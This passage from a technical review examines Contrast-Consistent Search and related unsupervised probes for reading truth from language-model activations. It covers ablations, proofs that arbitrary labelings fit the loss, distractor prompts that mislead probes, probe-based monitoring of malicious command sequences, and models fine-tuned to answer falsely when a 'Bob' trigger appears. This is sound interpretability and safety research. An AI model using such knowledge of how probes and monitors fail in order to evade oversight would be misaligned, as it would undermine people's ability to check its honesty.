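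The reliability of CCS varied by dataset. At the answer token, it averaged 93% accuracy on Amazon, with almost no variation between seeds, but 71% on SNLI, an inference dataset, with a standard deviation of 14 points. To test whether combining two losses caused the instability, Schouten and Bloem trained probes with each loss alone on the five datasets where CCS had worked well. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over seeds, in percent.

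| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 |
| Amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 |
| IMDB | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |

Removing the confidence loss reduced accuracy to between 60% and 70%. Removing the consistency loss lowered it by at most six points, and not at all on two datasets, though the results usually varied more between seeds. On these datasets, most of the accuracy comes from the confidence loss, although consistency under negation was the original motivation for the method.

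The confidence loss is meant to rule out the useless probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tested whether it does anything else by blocking that probe in other ways. A probe can give 0.5 everywhere because its weights are all zero, so they fixed the length of the weight vector at one. It can also give 0.5 everywhere by using a direction in which the training activations don't vary, so they removed such directions from the data. These directions always exist when there are fewer training texts than activations per text. With both changes, the consistency loss alone still reached only 58% to 74% accuracy, so the confidence loss must do more than rule out that probe.

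The confidence term in the loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. It rewards probabilities close to 0 or 1, which require a weighted sum far from zero. If the activations along some direction are about 3 and −3, a weight of 1 is enough for probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. If they are about 0.1 and −0.1, the same probabilities require a weight of 30. When the length of the weight vector is fixed, the sums can only grow if the vector turns towards directions of high variance.

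Schouten and Bloem confirmed this effect by measuring how much of each probe's direction lay within the first few principal components of the activations. On IMDB, probes trained only for consistency had almost no overlap with these components, and ordinary CCS probes had more. Probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component, which is very high in a space of thousands of dimensions.

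High variance helps because the two texts of a pair are nearly identical except for the answer, so the property that distinguishes them is often among the largest sources of variation. This is especially true at the answer token. At the full stop, other properties can vary more than truth, so a probe trained only for confidence would probably do worse there. The ablation apparently used the answer token, since its accuracies with both losses match the results for that position. The results also depend on leaving out the constant b. With the constant, a probe trained only on the confidence loss can satisfy it by giving every text the same extreme probability.

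### Relative consistency

The consistency loss is lowest when p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) = 1, which holds when the weighted sums a and b are opposite, so that a + b = 0. The loss fails on its own because a + b is also close to zero when both numbers are tiny.

Suppose that along a direction of pure noise, a pair has a = 0.01 and b = 0.01. The probabilities are both 0.5025, and the consistency loss is 0.000025. Along a direction that tracks truth, the same pair has a = 3 and b = −2.6. The probabilities are 0.953 and 0.069, and the loss is about 0.00047, almost 20 times as high. Minimizing the consistency loss would therefore favor the noise direction, even though only the truth direction separates the two texts.

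Schouten and Bloem conclude that a good direction is one along which a + b varies little compared with a and b themselves. They call this relative contrast consistency. One way to measure it is the ratio

λ = Σ(a + b)² / Σ(a² + b²)

where the sums run over all pairs. The ratio is 0 if the two values in each pair are exactly opposite, about 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are identical. In the example, it is 2 for the noise direction and 0.01 for the truth direction. Multiplying a and b by the same number leaves it unchanged, so tiny values no longer have an advantage.

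They also measure it by subtraction, which gives a simpler formula:

Σ(a + b)² − Σ(a² + b²) = 2 Σ ab

The product ab is strongly negative when a and b are large in magnitude and have opposite signs, so the task is to find the unit-length direction that minimizes 2 Σ ab.

This problem has an exact solution. Let X₊ be the matrix whose rows are the normalized activations of the x⁺ texts, and X₋ the matrix for the x⁻ texts in the same order. For a direction v, a column vector of length one, the lists of values a and b are X₊v and X₋v, so

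2 Σ ab = vᵀMv, with M = X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊

An eigenvector v of M is a direction that M only stretches or reverses, so that Mv = νv, where the eigenvalue ν is the scaling factor. Because M is symmetric, vᵀMv is lowest when v is the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue. Standard software computes all eigenvectors directly from the data, so the solution requires no seed or gradient descent. The sign is still undetermined, because v and −v fit equally well.

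Schouten and Bloem call this version difference-relative contrast (DRC). The version based on the ratio, which they call ratio-relative contrast (RRC), leads to a similar eigenvalue problem. They also tried starting from a − b, which should vary a lot along a good direction. This gives −2 Σ ab, so the eigenvectors are the same but in reverse order.

DRC differs from CRC-TPC only in maximizing the average of −2ab instead of a² + b² − 2ab. Suppose that along a noise direction a and b are unrelated and each has a variance of 10, while along the truth direction one is 2 and the other is −2. CRC-TPC scores the noise direction at 10 + 10 − 0 = 20 and the truth direction at 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, so it chooses the noise direction. DRC scores them at 0 and 8, so it chooses the truth direction.

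In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), Fry, Fallows and colleagues had earlier built a loss from the same sums and differences. Their midpoint-displacement loss rewards a direction that is nearly orthogonal to the midpoint between a pair's activations and closely aligned with the displacement between them. They argue that CCS also trades off these two aims. Their loss has a parameter that sets the balance, whereas DRC and RRC have no such parameter.

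### Comparison at two tokens

At the answer token, the choice of method makes little difference. Averaged over the nine datasets, the median CCS probe is 84.0% accurate, CRC-TPC 82.2% and DRC 83.0%. At the full stop, CRC-TPC drops to 68.9%, while the median CCS probe averages 83.6% and DRC 83.9%. The table gives the full-stop results in percent, with the range for CCS taken over 30 seeds.

| Dataset | CCS median | CCS range | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
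|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 92–92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 99–99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 98 | 98–99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon | 93 | 92–93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDB | 88 | 87–89 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank | 93 | 48–94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI | 85 | 81–93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA | 47 | 47–52 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| RTE | 57 | 45–68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

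Most of the gap comes from three datasets on which CRC-TPC was close to chance and the other methods exceeded 90%. On these datasets, the truth direction was among the principal components, but it wasn't the top one because something unrelated to truth varied more. The second component classified 97% of the cities statements and 92% of the Amazon reviews correctly, and the fourth classified 94% of the comparisons correctly.

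This limits the evidence that the contrast pairs produce the accuracy. CRC-TPC nearly tied with CCS in the original benchmark, where the last token almost always belonged to the answer. CRC-TPC does best at that position, so the near tie may not hold at others. At the full stop, the pairs alone were not enough, and a method also had to balance consistency against variance.

DRC and RRC match CCS almost exactly where CCS is reliable. Where CCS varies with the seed, their accuracy usually falls between its worst and best results. On EntailmentBank, CCS ranges from 48% to 94%, while DRC gives 89% every time. The CCS range overstates the risk of a poor result in normal use, because Schouten and Bloem report all the runs, while Burns and colleagues recommend keeping the one with the lowest loss. Removing the dependence on the seed does not guarantee high accuracy. On COPA and RTE, DRC is as close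 to chance as the median CCS probe.

### When the top direction is not truth

The eigenvalues partly explain these failures. Each one measures how strongly a direction contrasts the two texts of a pair. If the texts differ in only one clear property, one eigenvalue should stand out, as it does for Amazon. For COPA, two stand out, and for SNLI they decline gradually. Schouten and Bloem found these flatter patterns in the same datasets where CCS varied between seeds. They conclude that CCS is unstable there mainly because the pairs differ in more than one property, so CCS can find different properties with different seeds.

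COPA provides an example of such a second property. Each prompt describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects, and the two texts in a pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". At the answer token, the top DRC direction was 53% accurate. To find out what it tracked, Schouten and Bloem looked at the pairs with the strongest contrast along it. For a host who served dinner to his guests, the value along the direction was 3.2 when the text chose "His guests went hungry" and −2.3 when it chose "His guests were gracious". For a scientist who conducted an experiment, the value was high when the text chose that she fabricated her data and low when it chose that she validated her theory.

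The direction thus seems to separate bad events from good ones. When neither option was clearly worse, as with a car that either accelerates or has a door open, both values were near zero. The evidence consists of selected examples, and Schouten and Bloem don't report how often sentiment predicts the value. But sentiment was already in a standard dataset, not added to mislead the probe, and in Llama-2-7b it produced a stronger contrast than the right answer did.

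The second DRC direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the 30 CCS probes, at 68%. Llama-2-7b therefore represented some information about the right answers that most CCS runs didn't find. The second principal component of the differences was right 71% of the time, so the main obstacle on COPA was choosing among directions. A researcher without labels can tell from the eigenvalues that there are two candidates, but not which one is truth. Schouten and Bloem used the right answers to find out.

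A further experiment found several truth-related directions in one dataset. For each city, Schouten and Bloem wrote four statements, saying that it is or is not in its actual country, and that it is or is not in an incorrect one. They applied DRC to all four together. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether they named the correct country, and the third by whether they contained a negation.

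The first two directions give the same answers for affirmative statements and opposite answers for negated ones. For example, "Paris is not in Italy" is true, but the claim it negates is false. So two directions can agree on every affirmative statement in a dataset and still represent different properties. Roger's 20 probes could differ in a similar way, and their accuracy on the benchmark would not reveal it.

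## Proofs and experiments on what else the objective accepts

Burns argued for CCS on the assumption that few properties besides truth take opposite values for a statement and its negation. On COPA, however, the contrast between good and bad events was stronger than the contrast between right and wrong answers. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research challenged the assumption with two proofs and a set of experiments. The proofs show that the loss alone doesn't favour truth over any other way of sorting the questions.

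### Any labeling fits the loss

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could depend on whether the question has an even number of letters, or on a coin toss. According to the first theorem, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and predicts h(q) for every question q.

The proof constructs this probe by giving the two texts of each question the probabilities

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

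Inserting these into the two losses gives

L_consistency = [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0

L_confidence = min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0

The second line holds because h(q) is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so zero is the optimum. The probe's averaged answer is

p̃(q) = ½ [h(q) + (1 − (1 − h(q)))] = h(q)

so the probe predicts exactly the labeling it started from.

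The table applies this to four questions, with coin tosses for h.

| Question | Right answer | h | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 22+59=237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Italy? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is ice frozen water? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe gets two of the four questions right and has a loss of zero. Four questions can be labeled in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and each labeling has a probe with zero loss. Only one of the 16 labelings matches the right answers, and one other reverses them all.

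The theorem holds because the loss scores each pair separately. The probabilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a loss of zero, so either text in a pair can count as true, regardless of the choice for other questions.

The second theorem covers trained probes, which always have some loss because σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1. For any probe and any labeling, there is another probe that has exactly the same loss and predicts that labeling. The new probe keeps both probabilities of a pair where the original prediction agrees with the labeling, and replaces each p with 1 − p where it doesn't.

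For example, suppose a probe gives a pair the probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, so p̃ = 0.65 and the prediction is "Yes", but the target label is "No". Subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.4, so p̃ = 0.35 and the prediction becomes "No". The consistency loss stays at 0.25. The symmetric confidence loss stays at 0.01, because the smallest of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4 is the same before and after. The theorem depends on this symmetry, since the original confidence loss would fall from 0.36 to 0.01.

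### What a linear probe can fit

Both theorems allow a probe to be any function from texts to probabilities, but CCS trains a probe that takes a weighted sum of activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent these labelings, or that training would find them.

Some linear algebra shows when a linear probe can represent them. Suppose there are n training pairs, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the weighted sums for the two texts of pair i. Since normalization gives each half a mean of zero, any choice of weights satisfies

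a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 0 and b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = 0

Suppose also that the model has more activations than there are training texts, and that the normalized activations have no linear dependencies except those created by subtracting the means. Then for any values of aᵢ and bᵢ that satisfy the two equations, some set of weights produces exactly those values.

Take any labeling that gives 1 to half of the questions. Let aᵢ = 3 and bᵢ = −3 for questions labeled 1, and aᵢ = −3 and bᵢ = 3 for the rest. Because the labeling is balanced, both sums are zero, so suitable weights exist. The probabilities in every pair are 0.953 and 0.047, which gives a loss of about 0.002, and larger weights would lower it further. Under these conditions, a linear probe can fit random labels as well as true ones. Unbalanced labelings also work if the rarer label gets larger values, and the only exceptions are labelings that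 give every question the same answer.

Whether the guarantee's conditions hold depends on the set-up. Training on 600 questions in one wording uses 1,200 texts, which is fewer than GPT-J's 4,096 activations but more than UnifiedQA's 1,024. In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues trained on several wordings at once, so the texts outnumbered the activations in both models and the guarantee didn't apply. Farquhar and colleagues used one wording per dataset.

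A probe can fit coin tosses on its training questions, but its probabilities on new questions will rarely be confident and opposite. A researcher can detect this without labels by measuring the loss on questions left out of training. Other properties that the model represents are harder to distinguish from truth, because a probe for one of them will also have low loss on new questions.

Which of these properties a probe finds depends mainly on salience. Training tends to reach the most salient property first, because the confidence loss favours directions of high variance. Truth may be the most salient property in a dataset, but the method does not ensure this. Farquhar and colleagues add that the prompt, the optimizer and the choice of model can all affect the outcome, and that there is no good argument that any of them favours truth.

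The predictions of CCS and CRC-TPC agreed more often than those of two independent methods with the same accuracies would. This fits the idea that both find the most salient contrast, although any two good classifiers tend to miss the same hard questions.

### Random words after a review

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on T5, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions), and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They trained CCS from 50 random starts in each setting and compared it with CRC-TPC and k-means, a clustering algorithm they used to divide the pair differences into two groups.

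In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of half of the IMDB prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the others. A prompt then ended with, for example, "the sentiment of this example is positive. Banana". On Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but accuracy fell to 50% with them. CRC-TPC, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by the random word, with 100% accuracy.

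This result is puzzling at first, because both texts of a pair end in the same random word. A probe that detected "Banana" would give both texts the same probability, which violates the consistency condition. The probe must be using a combination of the random word and the answer. Consider a feature that is +1 when "positive" comes with "Banana" or "negative" comes with "Shed", and −1 otherwise:

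| Random word | Text ending in "positive" | Text ending in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

The two texts in a pair always have opposite values, as the loss requires. Both columns average zero, so normalization removes nothing. A probe that follows this feature assigns "positive" the higher probability for every Banana question and "negative" the higher probability for every Shed question, so its predictions reveal the random word.

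Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) describe this mechanism in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. The mechanism requires the model to represent the combination along a separate direction, and they cite evidence that language models do this even for pairs of features with no obvious connection. Truth in this task is also such a combination, because a text is true when "positive" follows a favourable review or "negative" follows an unfavourable one. Replacing the random word in the table with the review's sentiment would give the truth feature. A normalization that removed all such combinations would therefore also remove truth.

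The effect was less consistent on other data. On Chinchilla with DBpedia, CRC-TPC and k-means still found the right topics, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the random word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, though some of its CCS probes also learned the random word.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a logistic regression with labels, which did well throughout. But they report its accuracy on the training data, where a linear classifier with enough activations as inputs can fit any labels. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and tested on held-out reviews. Logistic regression classified 94% of these correctly and CCS 53%. The sentiment of the reviews was therefore still easy to read from the activations, but CCS no longer found it.

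### Alice's stated opinion

The second experiment replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt introduces her as an expert on film reviews and adds, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." The review comes next, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The prompt ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

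On Chinchilla, all three methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. The CCS probes were more uniform than in the random-word experiment, and activations from other layers gave similar results. One mention of her opinion was enough in Chinchilla and T5, but a clear effect in T5-FLAN-XXL required several repetitions, such as "She says it's clearly positive".

Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word after "I think it is". The two texts of a pair always differ in this respect, too. This explanation is simpler than the idea that the probes found a simulated person's beliefs, and it fits equally well.

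The wording of the prompt also weakens the result as evidence against CCS. If everyone copies Alice's answers, a speaker who says "I think it is positive" is literally telling the truth exactly when Alice thinks the review is positive. A probe for the truth of the whole text could therefore give the same predictions, though these wouldn't help a researcher who wants to know about the review itself. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with random words.

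Laurito and colleagues found that in Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion reduced the average accuracy of CCS on the reviews to 56%, but only a few probes learned to predict her opinion. Probes learned to predict it more often in other models, though less often than in the original experiment.

### Alice's implied opinion

In the third experiment, the prompt doesn't state Alice's opinion on the final question. The task is to choose between two topics for a text from DBpedia, and each prompt contains three examples that Alice has already answered. In the ordinary version, she answers all three correctly. In the modified version, she gives the wrong answer whenever the text is about a company, and the prompt explains that she dislikes capitalism. The final question ends with Alice saying "Choice 1" or "Choice 2".

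Half of Farquhar and colleagues' texts were about companies. They used only the other half to decide which side of each probe counted as true. Otherwise, they could have missed a probe that was wrong about every company, because reversing its labels would have made those answers look right.

With the ordinary examples, CCS on Chinchilla was accurate for both company texts and other texts. With the modified examples, almost half of the probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies while still classifying the other texts well. The probes differed only in their random initialization, so chance determined whether a probe predicted the topic of the text or Alice's answer. CRC-TPC and k-means stayed accurate on the company texts.

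The result has not held in smaller models. In T5, CCS mostly separated company texts from all others, with or without the modified examples, and T5-FLAN-XXL gave accurate answers in every setting. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in any of three models. In Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate in all settings and none consistently followed Alice. They suspect size explains the difference, because Chinchilla is ten times as large as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's bias more clearly.

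The zero-shot results from this failed replication show that the modified examples lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on company texts from 96% to 39%, because the model usually gave the answer Alice would give. Most probes still identified the topic, even though these examples were a more effective misleading prompt than the quiz with absurd answers that Burns and colleagues used. The experiment therefore favours CCS in Mistral-7B and counts against it in Chinchilla.

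As in the previous experiment, the final sentence is about what Alice says, so completing it with her wrong answer makes it true. A probe that matched her answers could be tracking the truth of that sentence. The experiment still shows that "true" is ambiguous in such a prompt, and that CCS gives no control over which meaning a probe finds.

### Normalizing clusters separately

If a distracting word works by combining with the answer token, normalizing the Banana and Shed questions separately might remove its effect. Within the Banana questions, the combined feature is always +1 for "positive" texts and −1 for "negative" ones, so normalizing would subtract these constants and leave zeros. The truth feature would remain, since both groups contain favourable and unfavourable reviews.

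Laurito and colleagues developed a way to do this without knowing the groups in advance:

1. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair. This largely cancels whatever differs between the texts, including which one is true, and keeps what they share, such as the random word.
2. They pass the averages to HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and decides how many there are.
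3. They normalize each cluster separately, again with one mean for the x⁺ texts and another for the x⁻ texts.
4. They train CCS or CRC-TPC on the result as usual.

For testing, they normalized all the questions together, because a probe should also work on new data outside the old clusters. The table gives percent accuracy on the reviews for Mistral-7B, averaged over 50 fits.

| Method | Random words, ordinary normalization | Random words, by cluster | Stated opinion, ordinary normalization | Stated opinion, by cluster |
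|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| CRC-TPC | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 94 | – | 85 | – |

Cluster normalization raises the accuracy of CCS by more than 20 points in both experiments, but CCS remains 17 points below the labelled probe in the random-word experiment. Normalization improves CRC-TPC only with random words. Across six models, the gains are smaller for the stated opinion than for random words, and in Phi-2 cluster normalization makes the probes worse at judging reviews that include Alice's opinion.

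The method needs each cluster to contain both kinds of answer. If every Banana review were favourable, normalizing that cluster would erase truth along with the random word, just as ordinary normalization does when every answer is "Yes". Small clusters can have this problem by chance. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters of five questions, and if answers are evenly balanced overall, five random questions all have the same answer one time in 16. They also point out that the method assumes the average of a pair contains no information about truth, which seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

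Cluster normalization can't remove an influence that is the same in every prompt. Laurito and colleagues showed this on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, many of them written to trick a model. They compared an ordinary prompt with one containing instructions to research carefully "without falling prey to any common myths" and one in which the same instructions come from a Professor Smith. CCS accuracy was 66%, 73% and 76% for the three prompts with ordinary normalization, and 65%, 74% and 76% with cluster normalization. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier found a similar dependence on the prompt in Chinchilla, using TruthfulQA.

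Laurito and colleagues see this as the unsolved problem of distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates knows. But the labelled probe was 81% accurate with all three prompts, so the same amount of information about the right answers was available each time. The instructions may instead have made that information more salient. In either case, a researcher without labels wouldn't know which prompt to trust.

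### How far artificial prompts count against CCS

The random-word experiment shows that a property unrelated to truth can satisfy the CCS loss and be what the method finds instead of truth. It doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary data. A defender of CCS can object that nobody adds random words to the questions they want answered, and Farquhar and colleagues agree that such a clear-cut feature is unlikely in a real dataset.

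Burns claimed only that the list of candidates would be short, not that truth would be the only one on it. In the companion post, he accepts that a model may represent a particular person's view when the prompt asks for it. The prompts with Alice include her opinions, so Burns would expect her view to be among the candidates.

Farquhar and colleagues dispute that the list of features that satisfy the objective would be short. They argue that a model that predicts Internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and many celebrities, and has room for a great many features. This is plausible, but neither side counted such features in a model.

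The random words are a greater problem for the proposal than Alice, because they add candidates that aren't anyone's beliefs. If the loss were the only test, Burns's search for further uncorrelated features would continue for a long time. For four questions, the labelings 1100, 1010 and 1001 are balanced and mutually uncorrelated, and each has a probe with zero loss. For n questions, there can be up to n − 1 such labelings. Checking the loss on new questions would eliminate those the model doesn't represent, but a feature like the random word would pass. A person could dismiss that feature after noticing that one group of questions ends in "Banana", but might miss a subtler pattern, such as a slight difference in style.

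### Distractions in more realistic data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and other methods on data closer to what a user might have. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. The other methods included zero-shot prompting, PCA (their name for CRC-TPC), probes trained with the correct labels, and probes trained with labels on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

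Internal coherence maximization also works without labeled data. It searches for true/false labels that are logically consistent and each of which the model can predict from the others. Canavan and colleagues instead used bootstrapped prompting, which is about as accurate and takes less compute. In this method, the model labels examples, then labels them again with the first labels included in its prompt.

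One test used school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K. Each prompt gave one correct and one incorrect solution, and the task was to identify the correct one. Canavan and colleagues then added a distraction to one of the two solutions at random:

| Distraction | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution's answer | A drop of more than 10 points for most methods |
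| The solution has extra punctuation | Within 5 points for most methods |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points for most methods |

Prompting and probes trained on easy labels were also vulnerable, so the problem isn't specific to the CCS loss. Punctuation and tense had little effect, which means an arbitrary pattern in the text doesn't necessarily displace truth. The professor's opinion did more harm, presumably because it affects which answer a model predicts. Cluster normalization didn't appreciably improve CCS or PCA here, possibly because the professor names a different number in each problem, so the prompts don't form two separate clusters as they do with "Banana" and "Shed".

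Two further tests used distractions that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for accuracy, which was unrelated to political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political-leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers of nearly all methods, including CCS, still matched political leaning better.

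An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether a politician's claim is accurate, so missing knowledge could explain part of this failure. It is a weaker explanation for the results on Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, because a comment's text normally shows whether it is sexually explicit. When the prompt asked about explicitness, the answers from CCS and most other methods matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this. The test is good evidence that these methods can pick up a more salient feature instead of the one the prompt asks about, even when nobody has planted a distraction.

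### Unbalanced and unanswerable questions

Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct solutions in the mathematics training data. Normalization removes a truth value that is the same in every example, so CCS should fail when the solutions are all correct or all incorrect. CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, but to the researchers' surprise, both did about as well on only incorrect solutions as on balanced data, or better. Perhaps the model detects some errors more clearly than others, so the truth signal varies in strength among wrong solutions. Subtracting the mean would leave that variation for a probe to find.

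A more practical test was to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones that download and run harmful software. Almost all examples in real monitoring are safe, so the test used training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing scores 0.5.

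On balanced data, CCS reached about 0.75 with the smaller model. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons rather than the command data exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model and 0.67 with the smaller one. In a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute the weak results on balanced data partly to salient features such as answer length.

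The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give the solutions very high or very low scores and place the opinions in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from within the mathematics problems:

R = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (m_G − m_P)²]

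Here Var(G) and m_G are the variance and mean of the mathematics scores, and Var(P) and m_P are the variance and mean of the political scores. If half the mathematics scores are 3 and half are −3, and every political score is 0, R is 1. If the political scores are also split evenly between 3 and −3, R is 0.5, so the method is as confident about political opinions as about mathematics.

On the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but R stayed below 0.6 for every method that had no labels for these questions. Canavan and colleagues trained a supervised probe to give opinions a probability of 0.5. It did well on both measures, so the activations contained the necessary information.

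CCS separated mathematics from politics instead of true from false. The subject is the same in both texts of a pair, but it can combine with the answer token just as "Banana" did. Bootstrapped prompting also failed, classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is artificial. The large difference between the two kinds of question probably made the CCS failure more likely.

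### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many directions, since truth might be a less salient property than the most prominent one. They took 128 or 256 random probes or principal components and added up their scores. One version chose each probe's sign by whether it agreed with the others. A second gave more weight to probes that did well on the labelled number comparisons. They also trained a single probe on the sum of the CCS loss and an ordinary supervised loss for those comparisons, hoping that the easy labels would keep it from learning irrelevant properties.

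These methods sometimes did better than the existing ones, but none did so reliably. On LIAR, when the prompt asked for factual accuracy, only combinations of principal components gave answers that matched accuracy better than political leaning. The same approach didn't avoid the distraction on Civil Comments, and a user without labels couldn't have told the two cases apart.

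## Replications on other models and other kinds of sentence

Of the six original models, only GPT-J predicts text strictly from left to right, and with it CCS answered just 61.7% of the benchmark's questions correctly. Most language models released since then work the same way. Later studies ran CCS on such models and on other kinds of text, including arithmetic, common misconceptions and harmful claims. Few repeated the original set-up closely. Some used CCS only as a baseline for another method, which gave researchers less reason to tune it.

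### Models that predict text from left to right

Such models are called autoregressive. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky and colleagues investigated what contributes to CCS's poor performance on them. They report improving that performance by replicating earlier work by Nora Belrose and Alex Mallen, and they studied the effect of putting several worked examples before the question.

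Burns's argument about GPT-n gives a reason to expect worked examples to help, since correct answers earlier in a prompt make a model more likely to represent what is true. But someone has to supply those answers, so with worked examples the method needs a few labels.

Bashkansky and colleagues also added early-exit baselines to the original experiments, following Halawi and colleagues. These baselines use the logit lens to read an answer from an intermediate layer. They make the comparison with CCS fairer, because a CCS probe can use any layer, whereas ordinary zero-shot prompting uses the last. If an early exit is as accurate as a probe on the same layer, the probe's advantage over zero-shot prompting comes from the layer, not from the search for a consistent direction.

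Halawi and colleagues found that exiting early helped GPT-J after examples with swapped labels but not after correctly labeled ones, so early exits are probably a serious alternative to CCS mainly when the prompt is misleading.

### A close repeat on reviews

In *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, a student project at Stanford, Byun and Baker stayed close to the original set-up. They corrected inconsistencies in the original code and ran it on one of the original models, RoBERTa retrained on MNLI. They tested CCS on the IMDB and Amazon reviews, with 13 prompts for IMDB and 11 for Amazon as in the original, and added topic questions from AG News and DBpedia to the training data.

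CCS was 87.5% accurate on IMDB and 88.9% on Amazon, compared with 83.5% and 79.4% for zero-shot prompting. But the zero-shot baseline was not calibrated. In the original benchmark, calibration raised RoBERTa's average zero-shot accuracy by 4.2 points, so a similar gain could eliminate CCS's 4-point lead on IMDB. The 9.5-point lead on Amazon is more likely to remain. Both datasets concern sentiment, so the project does not change the original finding that CCS was less accurate than calibrated prompting on RoBERTa across all ten datasets.

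The project also shows how much the probe's errors overlap with the model's. On Amazon, the two gave the same answer 82.4% of the time and therefore disagreed on 17.6% of the questions. Since exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, the share on which both were right is

(79.4 + 88.9 − 17.6) / 2 ≈ 75.4%

Per 100 questions, CCS thus corrected about 14 of the model's 21 errors and introduced about 4 new ones. CCS and the model were both wrong on about 7 questions, compared with only about 2 if their errors had been independent. By the same calculation, CCS corrected slightly under half of the model's errors on IMDB.

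Byun and Baker mainly wanted to identify which answers to trust. Their best filters accepted a CCS answer only if the probabilities of the two texts in a pair were far enough apart. On Amazon, such a filter could accept 39% of the answers with 99% of them correct, while the best filter based on the model's output could accept only 10% at the same accuracy. On IMDB, the figures were 29% and about 8%. These results are somewhat optimistic because Byun and Baker used the correct labels to find the best threshold, which a user without labels could not do, and measured the filter on the same questions.

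### Models trained to give false answers

The benchmark could not show whether CCS follows the truth or the model's own answer, because the two usually agree. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" does.

Bob's errors follow a rule. In addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "45 + 32 = 87" true and "45 + 32 = 77" false. In sentiment questions, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. Mallen and colleagues created 12 datasets of this kind and fine-tuned eight autoregressive models on each: six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

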